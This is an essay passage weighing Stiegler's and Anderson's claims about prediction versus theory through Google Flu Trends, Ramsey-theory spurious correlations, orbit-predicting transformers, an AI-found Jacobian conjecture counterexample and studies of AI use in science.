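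Google Flu Trends badly underestimated H1N1, a new strain of influenza that arrived outside the usual season in spring 2009. Google revised the model that autumn. In early 2013 it overestimated the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, giving a figure more than double the CDC's. In *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), David Lazer and colleagues found that its estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. For comparison, they built a simple model from the CDC's two-week-old reports and the time of year. Its average error was 0.311 percentage points, compared with 0.486 for Google's model. A model that combined the two had the lowest error, 0.232.

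Lazer and his colleagues saw two main causes. With 50 million candidate terms and only 1,152 data points to match, Google was likely to pick some terms that rose and fell with the flu but were unrelated to it. "High school basketball", for instance, ranked among the top hundred because the season runs through the winter. It fell outside the final 45, but Lazer's team thought the model was still partly detecting winter, which would explain why it missed an epidemic in spring. The second cause they saw was that Google kept changing its search engine. It began suggesting related searches in 2011, and in 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. These changes may have increased flu searches by healthy people. Outsiders could not settle the matter, because Google had not published its list of terms.

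As a defender of Anderson could point out, the simple competitor contained no theory of influenza either, so the failure doesn't show that prediction needs explanation. But Google's engineers couldn't know when the link between searches and illness would break without some idea of why people search. Someone who thought that people also search because they are frightened, or because a website prompts them, would have expected a news scare or a new feature to disrupt that link.

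The case also supports the modest version of Stiegler's closed-system argument, because Google was altering the behaviour it was measuring. The doctors' reports exposed the error because they came from outside Google's system. Engineers could have used them to correct the model every week, and the combined model suggests that the search data would then have been valuable.

### Meaningless regularities

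Calude and Longo set out to prove a general version of the worry about chance matches, using Ramsey theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how large a collection must be before some pattern is bound to appear. For example, any group of six people includes at least three who all know one another or at least three who are all strangers. To see why, consider one of the six, Anna, who must either know at least three of the other five or be a stranger to at least three. If she knows three, then either two of them know each other and form a trio of acquaintances with her, or no two do and the three are mutual strangers. The same reasoning works if she is a stranger to three.

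The pattern depends only on the number of people. Similarly, every string of nine 0s and 1s contains three equal digits that are evenly spaced, whatever produced the string. Eight digits are not enough, since 01100110 contains no such triple. Ramsey's theorem extends this to groupings of any size. However an analyst sorts sets of items into a fixed number of classes, a large enough database must contain a collection whose sets all fall into the same class, even if the data came from coin tosses.

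Calude and Longo call a correlation spurious if it appears in a randomly generated database. They show that almost all long strings are random, meaning that no program can compress them much. For example, fewer than one in 10⁸² strings of 2,048 binary digits can be compressed by 13.6 per cent. They conclude that the overwhelming majority of correlations in very large databases are spurious.

The paper's conclusion goes further than its proof. Almost all possible strings are random, but nobody compiles a database by picking from all possible strings. A record of daily temperatures, for example, is highly ordered and compresses well. The patterns that the theorems guarantee can also be tiny. Under a conjectured bound that the paper cites, a petabyte of data must contain seven equal digits at equal distances, a pattern too small to interest an analyst. The theorems do establish that a pattern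 is not, by itself, evidence of a cause, which is enough to refute Anderson's remark that with enough data the numbers speak for themselves.

A thousand unrelated variables form 499,500 pairs, of which about 25,000 will appear correlated by chance at the common 5 per cent level of significance. The number is often higher for records kept over time, because two series that both drift upwards will correlate even if they are unrelated.

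The usual reply is that researchers can retest the pairs that passed on fresh data. Of the 25,000 pairs, about 1,250 would pass a second independent test, about 62 a third and about three a fourth. This is a strong reply. Calude and Longo say they do not object to data mining as such, and they accept that many sound studies have used it.

Fresh data do not help, however, when two things share a cause, as basketball searches and flu do every winter. Nor do they help if analysts keep testing against the same reserved data until something passes. The hardest case is a change in the world. The flu model passed its test on the weeks from 2007 and 2008, then failed in the spring of 2009. Similarly, testing a mortgage model on one more year of rising house prices would not have shown a bank how the model would perform when prices fell.

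## Machine learning in physics and mathematics: does prediction replace theory?

Google Flu Trends and the mortgage models made predictions about people, whose behaviour changes. The laws of planetary motion and the algebra of polynomials do not change, so physics and mathematics offer a cleaner test of whether prediction can replace theory.

### AlphaGo and after

Stiegler died in 2020, before chatbots came into general use, and his critique addresses machine learning mainly through a remark about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. In the Nanjing lectures, he names AlphaGo alongside big data as a machine that reproduces the analytical work of the understanding. AlphaGo had learned first from records of human games and then by playing against itself.

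AlphaGo fits Stiegler's critique in one respect, because it never had to question the rules that fix what counts as a move and who has won. But it fits poorly with his argument about closed systems, which implies that a system fed on its own records should decline. AlphaGo Zero, the successor DeepMind built in 2017, started with random moves and learned only from games against itself. After three days it beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none. It could improve this way because the rules of Go correctly determined the result of every game, however odd the moves had been. Google Flu Trends' estimates could not be checked until doctors' reports came in.

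Vanvlasselaer's French master's thesis, *Un avenir commun au sein de la société numérique* (2025), applies the critique to the recommendation algorithms of platforms such as YouTube and Facebook. He claims that these algorithms spare users the work of searching, sorting and weighing, and that users then lose the ability to form their own tastes. He adds that the platforms capture even technical knowledge. He also argues that techniques are now replaced in about a decade, while people form concepts almost as slowly as ever, so philosophers of technology mostly theorize after the fact about changes nobody can stop. A later case from mathematics bears on this last claim, but physics is the better place to begin.

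### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a neural network that predicts orbits has also learned Newton's law. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and recorded the bodies' positions at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, to predict the next position in each record. The network had 109 million adjustable numbers and represented each coordinate as one of 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide.

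The network predicted planets' positions in new solar systems almost perfectly. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that assumes the planet doesn't move. Someone who only wanted to know where a planet would be could have stopped at these predictions, as Anderson recommends.

Vafa's team then tested whether the network had learned Newton's law, under which the pull between a sun and a planet is *F = Gm₁m₂/r²*. They gave it the correct force at 1 per cent of the points on the orbits of our own solar system, trained it further on those, and had it fill in the rest, which it did poorly. They then trained it on the size of the force in thousands of other systems, and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law its answers followed. Five samples gave five different laws, all nonsense. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m₁*)), and three did not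 contain the distance *r*.

The team largely corrected for the fact that an orbit reveals almost nothing about the mass of a light planet, which could have made the test unfair. (A heavy planet and a light one would follow the same path.) In the test on our solar system, they rescaled the forces along each orbit so that mass dropped out. In the larger test, they supplied two correct forces from each system, which left only the distance to vary. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, and got nonsense again. A simple method that started from the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law in all five samples, so the failure came from the network rather than the search for formulas.

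The team found a clue to what such networks learn instead by using the board game Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves almost always chose a legal next move. But when the team trained these networks further to reconstruct the board, they often produced a wrong board on which the same next moves were legal. The original training had rewarded the networks for legal moves, and they had kept roughly as much information about the board as they needed to choose one.

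This is good evidence for the weak claim in Anderson's essay and against the strong one. The network predicted very well without any theory of gravity, but its success did not extend to a related question. Newton's formula does extend to related questions, as Carroll pointed out about Jupiter's moons. The team also tried a small version of the test on three commercial language models from 2025. The results were mostly poor, although Newton's law must have appeared many times in the models' training texts. These results are weak evidence about current systems, because the team did not tell the models that the numbers were forces and much stronger models have since appeared.

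How far does the failure depend on the design of the network? A good deal, it turns out. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, made three changes. They fed in exact coordinates instead of bins. They added small random errors to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to recover from its own mistakes. And they let it use only the last two positions. To see why the third change matters, take a short time step Δ*t*. Newton's law then gives, approximately,

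**r**(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2**r**(*t*) − **r**(*t* − Δ*t*) − (*GM***r**(*t*)/*r*³) Δ*t*²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at its current speed, and the last term is the sun's pull. A network given only two positions must compute the pull, because it is the only term those positions don't supply. A network given a hundred positions can instead fit an ellipse and continue the curve, as Kepler would have done.

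Liu and colleagues could read off the force almost exactly from the activity inside the two-position network, with a fit of 0.999 where 1 is perfect. From the hundred-position network they could read off the dimensions of the ellipse, with a fit of 0.998. The ellipse-fitting network also predicted better, since noise disturbed it less. An engineer choosing between the two by accuracy alone would therefore have kept the network that fitted Kepler's ellipses and discarded the one that computed Newton's force.

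That seems a fairly good measure of what Stiegler gets right. The researchers got the explanation only by building in a very general piece of theory from physics, that the next state depends on the immediate past; predictive success did not identify it. They also had to know to look for force, and they concede that the network never produces an equation. Their simulated suns all pulled equally hard, whereas in the data of Vafa and colleagues the suns' masses varied tenfold. Two positions aren't enough to work out how strongly an unfamiliar sun pulls; that takes at least three.

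The result does not, however, support the idea that machines can never form theories. Three modest changes were enough to move a network from curve-fitting to something like a force law. There is also some doubt about what either experiment measures. Vafa's team distrust readings taken from inside a network, because a quantity may be present there without affecting how the network handles a new task. Liu's team did not run the earlier test of new tasks on their network, so it is unclear whether it would pass.

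### The Jacobian counterexample

Mathematics is a harder case for Stiegler's critique. AI systems now prove major theorems and refute long-standing conjectures, and one refutation is short enough to follow in full.

A polynomial map in three dimensions takes three numbers and returns three others, using only addition and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant measures how the map stretches volume near each point. If the determinant is never zero, points close together always land in different places. The Jacobian conjecture held that points far apart must then land in different places too, and that another polynomial map can undo the first. Other kinds of maps can send distant points to the same place, much as a spiral staircase seen from above has no overlap between neighbouring steps but does between steps a full turn apart.

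Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a counterexample on social media, as Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* recounts. He had used the company's model Claude Fable, and he credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question. Writing *u* for 1 + *xy*, the map sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to the three numbers

*u*³*z* + *y*²*u*(4 + 3*xy*)

*y* + 3*xu*²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

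2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this by hand. For the second point, the third coordinate of the result is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0.

Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also checked the map with software, using the proof assistant Isabelle. Their entry, *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, is dated 20 July, the same day as the announcement. This is an excellent example of Stiegler's analytic certification, or checking by rule.

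Nothing in the formula showed why it worked. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that in this form the construction looks like a massive miracle. The determinant could have contained more than 1,300 nonconstant terms, all of which had to cancel, but three formulas of this degree have only 360 coefficients in total. Tao thought brute force was highly unlikely to find such a formula. Presumably something more structured guided the search, but the formula does not reveal what.

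The explanation that mathematicians found afterwards starts from multiplying polynomials. Take a linear polynomial and a quadratic one, and multiply them to get a cubic. The cubic (*t* − 1)(*t* − 2)(*t* − 3), for instance, arises in three ways:

- (*t* − 1) times (*t*² − 5*t* + 6)
- (*t* − 2) times (*t*² − 4*t* + 3)
- (*t* − 3) times (*t*² − 3*t* + 2)

So three different pairs have the same product, and the cubic alone doesn't determine which pair it came from. But if one already knows the pair roughly, and the linear factor shares no root with the quadratic, one can still tell which root belongs to which factor, because a small change to both leaves their roots well apart. Like the staircase, multiplication is then reversible near a known pair, even though it is ambiguous overall. (One can also double one factor and halve the other without changing the product, but a further condition removes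 that freedom.) The three points that the counterexample sends to the same point correspond to the three ways of splitting a cubic.

A linear and a quadratic polynomial together have five coefficients, and imposing two conditions on them leaves a three-dimensional space. For a counterexample, that space has to be equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space, and there is no obvious reason why it should be. Tao shows by calculation that it is, for a suitable choice of the second condition, but admits that he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation.

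Tao's account is theory in the full sense. Other mathematicians can criticise it and try the same idea on other products, and Tao identifies exactly where understanding stops. His account also goes further than *Jacobian Conjecture*, in which Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen complain that AI systems in general do not explain their answers. Their paper explains which terms appear in the map but leaves the coefficients as an open problem. In Tao's construction, the algebra determines the coefficients, up to trivial changes of variable.

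Tao's post is dated 21 July, one day after the announcement, and by then others had already found the geometric explanation. This case does not fit very well with Vanvlasselaer's claim that concepts form slowly, although the explanation came quickly in large part because it drew on concepts that mathematicians had spent generations developing.

The case does not test Stiegler's view that nobody can delegate the invention of categories, because nobody in it invented one. Tao explained the map with roots, factors and symmetries that algebraists have long used. On the surface, the division of labour matches the one Stiegler describes, since a machine produced an object, software checked it and people made sense of it. But the human and machine roles were not fully separate, as Tao discloses that he discussed the problem with a chatbot and had it confirm several of his calculations.

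The case, along with the theorems that AI systems have proved, rules out one reading of Stiegler, on which machines can only correlate. A proof is valid or invalid regardless of the statistics of earlier proofs, and a single counterexample refutes a conjecture that survived every previous attempt to disprove it. Stiegler can avoid this reading because he counts deduction as analysis. But if solving famous open problems is only analysis, he would have to accept that analysis includes much that mathematicians used to regard as insight.

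### Solving and understanding

Twenty-five Fields Medallists, including Tao, addressed that difficulty in the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published on 11 September 2026. A week earlier, AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in the field, according to Howlett in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*. The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems in many areas of mathematics. They object to companies using such problems as a benchmark, because solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, a solution was a reliable sign of new ideas, which others then discussed and simplified until students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that a flood of hastily announced true-or-false answers will cut that process short.

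Their worry is close to what Stiegler meant by proletarianization, but unlike him they seem to grant that a machine can have an idea. They write that "AI-conceived ideas" would never become fully alive unless mathematicians developed them and worked them into the subject. They reserve for people the work of passing ideas on, which is a more defensible position than ruling out machine invention because it does not depend on what the next system can do.

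The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, objected in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that mathematicians have changed their minds before about what counts as understanding. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Nguyen expects that it may take a whole community of mathematicians to interpret what an AI system produces, and he doesn't regard this as a fault. He is right that understanding was already collective, but a community needs time and new members to achieve it, and the medallists' complaint is largely about pace and the training of students.

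In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) puts part of the blame on the profession. He argues that machines now produce a real but narrow part of mathematics, and that this part was always a residue of the work rather than its product. In his view, the field was rewarding the residue as if it were the product long before AI. If so, automation has exposed a mistake in how mathematicians earned credit, and slower automation would not have corrected it.

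### A surplus of hypotheses

Anderson forecast that scientists would stop framing hypotheses, but many now have more than they can test. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average and that they put most of that time back into research. Nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, according to Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) treats how to check AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for science funders.

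A computer alone can determine who won a game of Go or whether an algebraic proof is valid, but a biologist with a promising molecule has to grow cells and wait. Anderson thought testing was obsolete, but it has become scarce. Scientists report a backlog of tests, which they would not have if they thought correlation was enough. Anderson's weaker claim has done better, since Codreanu and colleagues counted more than 2,600 specialized AI models in use across the disciplines, for tasks such as predicting protein structures and the weather.

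Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) provided evidence relevant to Stiegler's fear of levelling in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, which examines what scientists choose to study. They used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers relied on AI, and checked its choices against human experts' judgments. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations, and became leaders of research projects 1.37 years earlier. But collectively, research that used AI covered a 4.63 per cent narrower range of topics, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22 per cent less.

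This is the best support so far for Stiegler's fear, but it is modest, because a narrowing of under 5 per cent is some way from the disappearance of knowledge. The direction of cause is also uncertain. AI works best where data are plentiful, so scientists may take it to fields that were already crowded, and ambitious scientists may be quicker to adopt it. Felten's point about spinach and muscles therefore applies here too, even with a sample of 41 million papers.

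The survey evidence is mixed. Codreanu's respondents reported a shift towards safer questions, but also more insights from across fields. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) analysed some 207,000 research sessions with its model Claude. Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that the scientists used Claude most where it already performed well, and not on the problems they considered hardest. If that habit lasts, it could steer research towards whatever machines do easily, which is a more specific danger than the averaging Stiegler had in mind.

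Stiegler also thought that people stop asking questions when they are given the answers first. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists had sent to ChatGPT. Scientists looking for a direction often asked it to propose what to investigate. Once they were working on a specific question, they typically supplied the question or idea themselves and asked for help refining or judging it. The scientists followed up on about a third of the answers, with more questions or requests for changes. The messages can't show whether they checked the other two thirds elsewhere or just believed them.

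Employees of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic led or co-wrote these three studies of how scientists use AI, and each study used records of its own company's product. Self-reports have a further weakness, because a scientist may count a hypothesis as part of the backlog even if it isn't worth testing. Citation records are more independent but take longer to become available, and papers written before the recent advances in mathematics cannot show the effects of those advances. Citation records also don't measure the loss of exceptions, which is what Stiegler feared. In a count of topics across 41 million papers, an exception is a single point that looks the same as an error until other people take it up.
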